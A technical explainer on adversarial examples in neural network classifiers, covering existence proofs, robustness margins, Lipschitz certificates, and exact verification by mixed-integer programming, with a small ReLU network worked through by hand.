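# Existence Proofs and Robustness Margins for Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks, and Their Use in Training

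## What it means for an adversarial example to exist

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though it gets the original right. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the alteration is too faint to see, and an image classifier that recognised the original labels the altered version as a different object. Part of the subject is mathematical and involves proving that such an input does or does not exist near a given one, and measuring the distance to the nearest one. The rest is the engineering problem of training a neural network so that none exists within a stated distance.

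Two groups discovered adversarial examples independently, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered malicious PDF files until detectors passed them as harmless. They minimised the "malicious" score while keeping the altered file within a maximum distance of the original. Earlier attacks of this sort had covered only linear classifiers and a related convex kind. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead fixed the wrong class and searched for the smallest change that produces it. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

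### Networks as score functions

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing a numerical score for each class and picking the class with the highest score. Many networks also pass the scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities but keeps their order, so the pick never changes. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. The inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another form the decision boundary.

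The scores come out of a chain of layers. The input x is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a grey image. A layer multiplies that list by a matrix W, adds a list b, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

The entries of W are the weights, the entries of b are the biases, and each entry of h is the output of one neuron. The next layer takes h as its input, and the last layer has no ReLU. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses this standard feedforward form, though other functions can replace the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. They don't change after training, so the trained network is a fixed function that we can prove theorems about.

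A very small case is worth having at hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1/2.

The network takes a single number x as input. Its hidden layer has two neurons, both with weight 1 and with biases 0 and −1, and its output layer has weights 1 and −1 and bias −1/2. The network predicts the positive class when the score is zero or higher. At x = 2 the neurons output 2 and 1, so the score is 1/2 and the prediction is positive. The score is −1/2 for every x up to 0, rises linearly to 1/2 at x = 1, and stays there, so the prediction changes at x = 1/2. These values are easy to work out by hand, so the network is a good check on methods whose output is harder to judge.

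### The definition and its four ingredients

Nobody can say whether an adversarial example exists until four things are fixed: the nominal input x, meaning the unaltered input that the network classifies correctly; its true class; a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change; and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. Rambau and Richter, in *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, use all four. In substance, an input x′ is an adversarial example for x when

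- the change is within the budget, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε;
- x′ has the same true class as x;
- the network returns that class at x and a different one at x′.

(Some authors write < in place of ≤, which matters only for an example lying exactly at the limit.)

The condition on the true class is the hardest to check because no formula gives the true class of an arbitrary grid of pixels. Petersen and Zech postulate a "ground-truth classifier" that stands for human judgement, with an extra label for nonsense inputs such as pure noise. Rambau and Richter, who worked with small pictures of clothing, judged by eye whether each altered picture still belonged to the same class as the original. They also cite an estimate that people classify these pictures correctly only 83.5% of the time, so the true class is much less certain than the notation implies.

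Most work therefore drops the condition and assumes that the budget is too small for the true class to change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts as adversarial any input within the budget for which the network's answer differs from the label of x. Brau and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust at x if it returns the same answer at every input within distance ε, whatever the true class. This is sensible because a computer can check a property of the network alone. But a network that gives the same wrong answer at x and throughout the neighbourhood still counts as ε-robust. And if the budget is large enough to include inputs of another true class, a network that classifies them all correctly does not count as robust.

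The small network illustrates the second problem. Suppose the positive class consists of the inputs above 0, and let the nominal input be x = 2. The network wrongly classifies 0.45 as negative, and 0.45 is at distance 1.55 from x, so it is an adversarial example for a budget of 1.6. The network also classifies −1 as negative, but this is correct, so −1 is not an adversarial example under any budget. A definition that ignored the true class would count −1 as an adversarial example for any budget of at least 3.

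### Two ways to measure a change

The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. For example, in a four-pixel image with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one change might brighten every pixel by 0.1, and another might brighten a single pixel by 0.2. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 0.2 for both. The maximum norm, the largest change to any one pixel, is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If the limit is 0.15 in the maximum norm, only the first change is allowed.

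The gap between a change's maximum norm and its Euclidean norm can widen with the size of the image. In a 28-by-28-pixel image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a change of size 0.1 in the maximum norm but 2.8 in the Euclidean norm. In general, the Euclidean size of a change to n pixels lies between its maximum-norm size and √n times that size, so a perturbation budget means little unless its norm is stated.

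Zhao describes the maximum norm as modeling many tiny simultaneous changes and the Euclidean norm as limiting their overall size. Zhao adds that neither models human perception perfectly. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left can be a very large change in both norms, though a viewer would hardly notice it. The norms do provide an explicit rule that two people can apply and get the same result.

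### Why existence without a budget is trivial

Suppose a network assigns one class to x and another to some input z, however far away. The distance from x to z is finite, so if the perturbation budget equals that distance, x has a differently classified input within that budget. The same argument works for every x.

The condition on the true class exempts a perfect classifier, which gives many different answers but has no adversarial examples. It helps less with an imperfect classifier, because if a network misclassifies even one member of a class, then for a large enough budget that input is an adversarial example to every member of that class that the network classifies correctly.

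According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, an attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed, if only by turning the input into a genuine member of another class. Practitioners use this trivial fact to test their attacks, since an attack that fails even without a limit is faulty. The guide recommends reporting the distance an unlimited attack needed instead of its success rate, which should be 100% for any network.

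The argument applies only if the network gives a second answer for some input, and some networks never do. For example, ReLU(x) + 1 is positive for every x. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025), a study of which outputs a network can produce, gives a similar example in which an attention layer, a component of modern language models, outputs only zeros because one of its weight matrices is zero. It can also be hard to tell whether a network ever gives a second answer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) formalizes the two-class version as the problem of deciding, from the weights of a network with one hidden layer and no biases, whether any input has a positive score. Finding an input with a non-zero score takes only polynomial time, but when the input has many dimensions, the paper's method can take time exponential in the number of hidden neurons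 to determine whether any input has a score of the opposite sign.

Real inputs are also bounded. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Szegedy and colleagues required every altered pixel to stay between 0 and 1. Other fields have stricter rules. Biggio and colleagues point out that someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but can't feasibly remove it. A network may therefore give a second answer only on inputs that aren't permitted. If the small network accepts only numbers from 1 to 3, its score is 1/2 on all of them, so no adversarial example exists, however large the budget.

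Bounds on pixel values also limit the distance between any two images. If pixels range from 0 to 1, two images are never more than 1 apart in the maximum norm, so a budget above 1 imposes no limit. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) found this error in the evaluation of a published defence, which had allowed changes of 2.0 per pixel and reported that attacks succeeded at most 30% of the time. An attacker with that allowance can swap any image for any other, so the figure reflected the weakness of the attacks. A better attack, limited to changes of 0.25 per pixel, reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

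Even a perturbation radius of half the pixel range is too large. With pixel values between 0 and 1, every image lies within 0.5 of uniform mid-grey in the maximum norm. If a network correctly classifies a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, its answer for the grey image must differ from its answer for at least one of them. So no classifier can label both pictures correctly and keep its answer fixed within 0.5 of each. This should not count as a fault, since the grey image shows neither animal.

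The remaining question is how close the adversarial example is to the original input. Ordinary testing is a poor guide to this distance because random changes almost never point towards the nearest example. Szegedy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, or a Euclidean distance of about 1.6) made it misclassify every training image. Larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors on the same images.

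### Four claims that get confused

"Adversarial examples exist for neural networks" can mean at least four things, depending on what is held fixed. Each requires a different proof and has different uses for an engineer.

The narrowest claim concerns one network and one input. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs cases where no adversarial example exists. It gives each rival class a convex score, finds the highest value that score takes at the corners of the box of allowed changes, and sets an offset slightly above that value. A convex function on a box is largest at a corner, so no rival can win anywhere in the box. These cases test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove automatically that no adversarial example exists. Such a proof guarantees that no allowed change to this input will change this network's answer, but every other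 input needs its own proof.

Some existence proofs cover almost all networks with random weights, so they apply broadly but allow exceptions. They assume that the weights are drawn at random, as they are before training, and show that a nearby adversarial example exists with high probability. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives a proof of this kind. An engineer can conclude from such a proof that an architecture offers no protection by itself, but can conclude nothing about a trained network, because it may be one of the exceptions and training does not choose weights at random.

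Claims about trained networks concern where the decision boundary ends up for given data and a given training method. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step, in a setting with training points at −1 and 1. A boundary at 0 is at distance 1 from both points. A boundary at 0.9 also classifies both correctly, but it is only 0.1 from the point at 1, so a small change to that input can cause a wrong answer. Engineers can use a theorem of this type to predict the result of a training recipe before running it, provided that the recipe and the data match the assumptions. Szegedy and colleagues also studied trained networks, but they observed adversarial examples in the particular networks they trained and did not prove that other networks have them.

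The broadest claim covers every classifier on a given distribution of data, whatever its architecture or training. Zhao explains it using the error set, which contains all the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In high-dimensional spaces, even a very small error set can lie close to most points. If the theorem's assumptions fit the data, only reducing the error rate would help, so engineers needn't look for a better architecture with the same error rate. Researchers dispute whether real images fit such assumptions, because images may have structure that the theorems leave out. The claim also concerns most inputs, without identifying which ones are at risk.

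A constructive existence proof gives a method for finding the adversarial example, such as taking one step of a computed length along the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Arguments about the size of error sets are usually non-constructive, meaning they show that an adversarial example exists but not where it is.

These theorems use sufficient and necessary conditions. A sufficient condition guarantees the conclusion. For example, if a network is correct at x and ε-robust there, no adversarial example exists within ε of x. A necessary condition must hold whenever the conclusion does, but may not guarantee it. For example, an adversarial example can exist only if the network makes a mistake somewhere, but there may still be none within the budget if every mistake is too far from the inputs the network gets right.

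## Choosing a definition of the robustness margin

Whether an adversarial example exists near an input depends on the perturbation budget, so it helps to have one number that settles the question for every budget. The robustness margin is the distance from the nominal input x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently:

r(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : the network's answers at x and at x + δ differ }.

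No allowed change alters the answer when the budget is below r(x), but any budget above r(x) allows a change that does. That change gives an adversarial example if the true class stays the same. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call r(x) the input margin in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* and list "minimum distortion" and "robust radius" as alternative names. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) call it pointwise robustness in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*.

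The definition uses an infimum (the greatest lower bound) because there may be no nearest input of another class. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1/2 has a score of zero at x = 1/2, which counts as positive, and a negative score for every smaller x. Measured from x = 2, the differently classified inputs lie at distances such as 1.51 and 1.5001 but never at exactly 1.5, so the margin is 1.5 even though no such input lies at that distance. If a network assigns every input to the same class, the margin is infinite by convention.

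Definitions also differ when the network misclassifies x. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measure the distance from x to the nearest input where the network's output differs from the true label of x, so the margin is zero if x is misclassified. If x is classified correctly, this equals the distance to the nearest input where the network's output differs from its output at x.

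The definition must also specify whether x + δ has to be a valid input, with every pixel in the permitted range and usually at one of 256 levels. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) drops both restrictions and points out that this can only make the distance smaller. The unrestricted margin is therefore safe to quote, since no valid image of another class can be closer.

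### The score margin is not a distance

The score margin is the highest class score minus the runner-up or, if the network outputs a single score, the absolute value of that score. Computing it takes one run of the network, whereas computing the robustness margin is intractable in general for large networks. But the score margin is measured in units of score. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every score margin ten times larger without changing any answer or robustness margin.

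Even without rescaling, inputs with the same score can have different robustness margins. The small network's score is 1/2 at x = 1, 2 and 100, but its robustness margins there are 0.5, 1.5 and 99.5.

For some networks, the score margin at least ranks inputs in the same order as the robustness margin. Ngnawé and colleagues call these networks margin-consistent. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget, some cutoff on the score margin separates the fragile inputs from the rest. They tested networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. Most of the networks had undergone adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs. The rank correlation between the two margins reached 0.86, though it was clearly weaker for two of the networks.

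That experiment only estimated the robustness margins, using an attack. Even so, the correlation is high enough that a running system can use the score margin to flag doubtful decisions with little computation, though the score margin can't guarantee anything about a particular input.

### One number for many inputs

An engineer comparing two networks needs to combine the margins of many inputs, and the result depends heavily on how.

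*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* takes the minimum over the training set and calls it the "robustness margin", so the phrase can describe either one input or a whole data set. With the paper's two training points at −1 and 1, the best possible minimum is 1. The paper proves that gradient descent approaches this value, but that the gap shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

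The minimum suits theorems of this kind, in which the network fits every training point. It is nearly useless on a test set, because a misclassified point counts as margin zero, so a single error makes the minimum zero.

Bastani and colleagues propose two statistics that one bad input can't dominate. Both use a budget ε:

- adversarial frequency, the probability that r(x) ≤ ε for an input x drawn from the data;
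- adversarial severity, the average of r(x) over the inputs with r(x) ≤ ε.

The second name is a trap, since a smaller number means a more severe problem. To estimate the statistics, one counts and averages over a test set. Here are two invented networks with five test inputs each and a budget of 0.1:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness margins | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
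| Minimum | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial frequency | 60% | 20% |
| Adversarial severity | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Network A is better by the minimum and by severity, and network B is better by frequency. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important than severity, and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. That seems right for a fixed budget. If the budget is a guess, severity deserves more weight, because lowering the budget from 0.1 to 0.08 would remove all of A's failures and leave B's.

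Robust accuracy, unlike the previous two statistics, depends on the true labels. Brau and colleagues define it as the probability that an input is both correctly classified and ε-robust, so it equals ordinary accuracy when ε is zero. It is the usual measure for comparing defences.

For safety-critical systems, Massena and colleagues distinguish robust accuracy, which measures how bad performance can get under a given budget, from the robustness margin, which measures how large a budget is needed to cause a given failure. They extend the margin to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. A change in one pixel's predicted class is rarely a failure there, so they define the margin as the smallest budget that pushes the share of correctly classified pixels below a chosen level.

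### Bounds on either side

Since the exact margin is usually out of reach, practitioners work with two substitutes. A certified radius is a distance within which someone has proved that the answer can't change. An attack distance is the distance to a differently classified input that a search has found. They always satisfy

certified radius ≤ robustness margin ≤ attack distance.

No adversarial example exists within a budget below the certified radius, and at least one exists within a budget at or above the attack distance. For budgets in between, these two values don't determine whether one exists. On a test set, certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound.

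When the certified radius is below the margin, the proof was too conservative, and a better proof could raise the radius without any change to the network. There is a gap above the margin if the search missed a closer adversarial example. We can measure only the total gap between the certified radius and the distance found by the search, so we can't tell how much of it lies on each side of the margin.

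The gap on the attack side can be substantial. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues ran three attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, using correctly classified images close to the boundary. DeepFool, a fast attack, found adversarial examples at an average Euclidean distance of 0.346. A much slower search, which needed about 50,000 passes through the network, averaged 0.289. Taking the smallest distance found for each image gave an average of 0.283. They treat this as the true distance, but it is still an attack distance, and a fourth attack might lower it.

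Relying on a single attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Bastani and colleagues retrained a digit recogniser on adversarial examples found with Szegedy and colleagues' search method. The new network was more robust than the old one when measured by that method, but not when measured by Bastani and colleagues' own method, which generally finds closer examples. The retraining had made the first method less effective but had done little to increase the margin.

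### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier there is no gap, because the margin has an exact formula. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, with its sign deciding the class. A change δ alters the score by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can do:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖\* ‖δ‖,

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. The dual of the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm itself, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. Any change that reaches the boundary must therefore have size at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*. Some δ always turns the inequality into an equality, so this bound is attained, and

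r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*.

Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), which gives a score of 5. The Euclidean norm of w is 5, so the Euclidean margin is 1, attained by adding (−0.6, −0.8) to x. The absolute values of the entries of w sum to 7, so the margin in the maximum norm is 5/7, or about 0.71, attained by lowering both coordinates of x by 5/7.

The two margins differ more as the number of inputs grows. If a linear classifier of 784-pixel digits has a weight vector w whose entries are all +1 or −1, then w has Euclidean norm 28 and its absolute values sum to 784. At an image with a score of 14, the Euclidean margin is 0.5, but the maximum-norm margin is only 0.018, because the effects of small changes to all 784 pixels add up.

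With several classes, the difference f_i − f_j between the scores of the predicted class i and another class j is also a linear function, with weights w_i − w_j. The margin is the smallest value of (f_i − f_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖\* over all other classes j. The class that gives this minimum is not always the one with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class can have a closer decision boundary if its weights differ more from those of class i.

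Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, use the distance to the boundary to predict the effect of random noise. Noise must be larger than the margin in Euclidean distance by a factor of order √d to change a linear classifier's answer with a fixed small probability, where d is the number of inputs. For the digit classifier above, √d is 28. This is why random testing is a poor guide to the margin. There are exceptions in other norms. For example, if the score depends on a single pixel, random noise in the maximum norm is about as effective as the best attack.

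They extend the result to curved boundaries that are nearly flat close to the input. The gradient at the nearest boundary point then replaces w. The gradient at x can't be used instead, because it can be quite different. In the small network, for example, the slope is 1 at the boundary point 1/2 but zero at x = 2, where both neurons are active and their slopes cancel.

DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly, each time to the linear approximation at the current point. At x = 2 it would have to divide 1/2 by zero. Bastani and colleagues' method would also fail there, because it searches only the region around x on which the network is linear. Here that region is x ≥ 1, where the score is always 1/2. A crude search that tries 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 succeeds at 0.4, giving an attack distance of 1.6, compared with the true margin of 1.5. A failed gradient attack is therefore not evidence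 of a large margin.

### The Lipschitz certificate

To get a certified radius for a nonlinear network, it is enough to know how fast the score can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if it never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor L:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. For a single score, an input x must move at least |f(x)| / L to cross the boundary, because the score has to change by |f(x)|. This distance is a certified radius. For a linear classifier, L equals ‖w‖\*, so the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

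With several classes, the network outputs a list F of scores, and L now limits the Euclidean change in the whole list. Let c be the winning class, j any rival, and m the score margin. The lead F_c − F_j is the product of F with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The Euclidean norm of that vector is √2, so a change δ in the input can reduce the lead by at most √2 L ‖δ‖. The lead is at least m to begin with. No rival can overtake the winner as long as

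‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L).

The factor of √2 arises because the top score can fall while a rival score rises. If the list of scores moves by a distance s, the most damaging move lowers the top score by s/√2 and raises the rival score by s/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2 s.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the theorem for any p-norm, with 2^(1 − 1/p) in place of √2. The factor is 2 in the maximum norm, provided that L is also measured in that norm. The paper states the theorem with a strict inequality, as above, because two classes can tie at exactly the certified distance.

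The certificate shows why a large score margin means little unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network, has a score margin of 10.2, but its decision boundary lies at a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 from the image. The second network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction and a certified radius of about 0.24. The formula then gives it a score margin of only about 0.34, a thirtieth of ResNet-56's.

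If anything, the comparison understates the gap between the two networks. The ResNet's 0.07 is the distance to a boundary point that someone found, so its margin may be smaller, while the other network's 0.24 is a lower bound, so its margin may be larger. The ResNet's lead fell by 10.2 over that distance of 0.07, or about 146 per unit, so its L is above 100. These figures come from a single image, and other images will give other ratios.

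The small network has slope 0 or 1 everywhere, so L = 1 and the certified radius at x = 2 is 0.5. The true margin is 1.5, three times as large. The certified radius is smaller because it allows for the score falling at the maximum rate from x = 2, when in fact the score stays flat until x = 1. For larger networks, the certified radius is also loose because the exact L is unknown and upper bounds that are quick to compute tend to be far too high.

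### Scores that equal the distance

Using a score function without the flat stretch fixes this. The function g(x) = x − 1/2 classifies every input as the small network does, so the decision boundary stays the same, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 1/2. Its Lipschitz constant is also 1, but its score at x = 2 is 1.5, so the certified radius now equals the margin.

A network with this property is a signed-distance classifier. The sign of its score gives the class, and the size of the score is the Euclidean distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues explain the condition through the gradient, which has length exactly 1 almost everywhere for the distance to a boundary, but can have any length up to 1 for a 1-Lipschitz score. Where the gradient is shorter than 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate underestimates the distance. Conversely,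 if a smooth score has a gradient of length 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary.

Most networks do not have this property, and Brau, Rossolini and colleagues look for a way to estimate the margin of an ordinary one. Their method computes the gradient once, at x, and follows that straight line until the score reaches zero. (With several classes, it does this for each rival and keeps the shortest result.) The length t of the path is an attack distance, so it can't be smaller than the margin. Their theorem adds a bound in the other direction. For any factor ρ between √2 and 2, there is a distance σ such that every input closer than σ to the boundary satisfies

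t/ρ < r(x) ≤ t.

A smaller ρ gives a tighter estimate but a smaller σ. The paper recommends ρ ≈ 1.461. For that value, a path of length 0.10 means the margin is between 0.068 and 0.10. The proof compares the gradient direction at x with the direction from x to the nearest point on the boundary. These directions are nearly the same close to a smooth boundary, and they remain nearly the same farther from the boundary if it is flatter.

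The theorem assumes a smooth score, a boundary of finite extent, and a gradient that is nowhere zero on the boundary. ReLU networks are not smooth, though the paper argues that a smooth function could stand in for one in practice. More seriously, nobody can compute σ for an arbitrary network. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues estimated it from test images as 0.59 for an MNIST network and 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then attacked inputs within those distances, using budgets of t/ρ that should have been safe. Every attack on the MNIST network failed, but a few succeeded on the CIFAR-10 network and on a network for pictures of clothing. So when σ is estimated, t/ρ is a good approximation to the margin but not a certified radius.

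### Stable answers can be wrong

As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate proves that a prediction is stable and does not prove that it is correct.

Suppose again that the true class is positive for every input above 0. At x = 0.25 the small network has a score of −0.25 and wrongly answers "negative". Since L = 1, its certified radius there is 0.25, which is also its exact margin. The certificate is valid, and it proves that the network is wrong at every input strictly between 0 and 0.5. Massena and colleagues avoid certifying such cases by setting the radius of a misclassified input to zero. This requires the true label, which is available for a test set but not for new inputs when the network is in use.

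## Deciding exactly whether one input has an adversarial example

For the small network at x = 2, the Lipschitz certificate rules out adversarial examples within a distance of 0.5, and a crude search finds one at a distance of 1.6. Neither method determines whether there are any in between. For a ReLU network, we can get an exact answer because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Each neuron is either active and passes on its weighted sum unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network becomes a linear function. Finding the nearest input of another class is then a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

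The trouble is that N neurons can be active or inactive in 2^N combinations. A mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, lets a solver handle the choice between active and inactive for each neuron together with the linear part.

### The network as a mixed-integer program

Fischetti and Jo published a model of this kind in 2018, and Rambau and Richter build on it. Take a neuron with weights w and bias b that receives the list h from the previous layer. The model gives it an output y, a slack variable s and a binary variable z, with

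w·h + b = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0,

z = 1 forces y = 0, and z = 0 forces s = 0.

Here y is the positive part of the weighted sum and s is the negative part. Without z, a sum of 3 could be split into y = 5 and s = 2. The binary variable z forces either y or s to be zero, so a sum of 3 gives y = 3 and a sum of −3 gives y = 0, as ReLU does.

Solvers need the two "forces" conditions as inequalities. If the weighted sum always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, these inequalities are y ≤ u(1 − z) and s ≤ −l·z. A neuron is stable if it is always active (l ≥ 0) or always inactive (u ≤ 0). Stable neurons need no binary variable, so only the unstable ones make the problem hard.

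The remaining constraints describe the question. Let x be the nominal input and x′ the altered one. For each entry j, the model adds a variable d_j with −d_j ≤ x′_j − x_j ≤ d_j, and it minimises the sum of the d_j. At the minimum, each d_j equals the absolute change in that entry, so the objective is the total absolute change. (The same approach works for the maximum norm, with one d for all entries.) Limits on pixel values are linear too. Finally, a chosen wrong class t must win by a factor:

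F_t ≥ (1 + γ) F_j for every other class j.

A factor makes sense only if scores can't be negative, so this model applies a ReLU to the last layer too. With γ = 0, a tie is enough. Rambau and Richter use γ = 0.2, which requires the wrong class to lead by 20% (unless all scores are zero). Requiring this lead makes the example more clear-cut but can push it farther from x. The robustness margin is the smallest distance found by solving the program with γ = 0 once for each wrong class.

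### Solving the small network by cases

The small network's score is f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1/2. To fit the model, write it as the difference between a positive-class score P = ReLU(x) and a negative-class score N = ReLU(x − 1) + 1/2, neither of which can be negative. The negative class wins or ties when N ≥ P. Two neurons give four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs covered | Where N ≥ P | Distance from 2 |
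|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x ≥ 1 | nowhere, since N = x − 1/2 and P = x | none |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x ≤ 1/2 | 1.5 |
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 0 | everywhere | 2 |
| inactive | active | none | nowhere | none |

The smallest distance is 1.5, so the solver returns the perturbation −1.5, and the margin is exactly 1.5. The solver stops on the boundary, where the two scores tie, because linear programs can't include strict inequalities.

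Setting γ = 0.2 changes the condition in the second row to 1/2 ≥ 1.2x. The nearest solution moves to about 0.417, at a distance of 1.583.

### A witness, a proof or a timeout

One can also fix the budget ε and ask only whether an adversarial example x′ exists with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, instead of minimising the distance. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call a program complete if it always answers such questions correctly given enough time. In practice a run ends with a witness (a specific adversarial example), a proof that none exists, or a timeout.

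Anyone can check a witness by running the network on it once, but a claim that no adversarial example exists depends on the verifier being free of errors, including rounding errors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. NeuralSAT, one of the stronger tools, still had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid witness. The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate program could check, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

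A yes-or-no verifier can also measure the margin, by bisection, because each answer shows on which side of the budget the margin lies. For the small network, start with the certified radius of 0.5 and the attack distance of 1.6:

- At a budget of 1.05, the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists, so the margin is at least 1.05.
- At 1.325 and then at 1.4625, it again proves that none exists.
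- At 1.53125, it returns a witness.

After four questions, the margin must lie between 1.4625 and 1.53125. Each further answer halves this interval, so ten questions in all would narrow it to a width of about 0.001. A timeout stops the search, but the last interval is still valid.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

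A network with one hidden layer is enough to show the idea. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "A or not B or C" becomes the penalty ReLU(b − a − c), which equals 1 if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only assignment that violates the clause, and 0 for every other assignment. A second kind of penalty discourages values that are neither true nor false:

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1),

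which equals a up to 1/2 and 1 − a above it, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

Let G be the sum of all the penalties. At a satisfying assignment, G = 0. If no assignment satisfies the formula, G is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding any point to the nearest assignment gives one that violates some clause. At the original point, that clause's penalty is at least 1 minus the total distance that rounding moved its three variables, and the second kind of penalty adds at least that distance back.

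The score is G − 1/2, and the nominal input sets every variable to 1/2. With two or more variables, the score at this input is positive. A budget of 1/2 in the maximum norm lets each variable take any value from 0 to 1, so the class can change within the budget exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for deciding this on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The problem is also in NP, because a short hint, the list of active neurons, reduces it to a linear program. No verifier can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

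This describes the worst case as networks grow, so it doesn't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify. Even networks built from logic formulas can be solved in practice. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, with 2 to 100 logical variables, and four tools solved them all. NNV and n2v found witnesses for all 50 satisfiable formulas but didn't prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable. A tool can stop once it finds a witness, without having to account for every case as it would in a proof.

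### Branch and bound

Solvers avoid checking all 2^N cases by discarding many at once. They first relax the problem by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. The input and output of an unstable neuron can then be any point in a triangle whose lower edges are the ReLU graph and whose upper edge is the line joining its ends. The relaxed problem is a linear program that allows every true behaviour of the network and some impossible ones, so its minimum distance can be too small but never too large.

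If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one. If its solution obeys the true ReLU rule at every neuron, it is also the solution to the real problem. Otherwise the solver branches by picking an unstable neuron and creating two subproblems, one with the neuron active and the other with it inactive. It can discard any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the distance of an adversarial example it has already found.

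Suppose the small network accepts inputs from −4 to 4. The second neuron's weighted sum, x − 1, then ranges from −5 to 3, and the relaxation allows an output of up to 3(x + 4)/8. At x = 2 this is 2.25, though the true output is 1. The relaxed N can therefore reach 2.75, which exceeds P = 2, and the solver gets a lower bound of 0 on the distance, which is useless. Next it branches on the second neuron:

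- If the neuron is active, N is always 1/2 below x while P is at least x, so there is no solution.
- If the neuron is inactive, N = 1/2, and the nearest solution is x = 1/2, where P has its true value.

The answer is again 1.5, after three linear programs and without ever branching on the first neuron.

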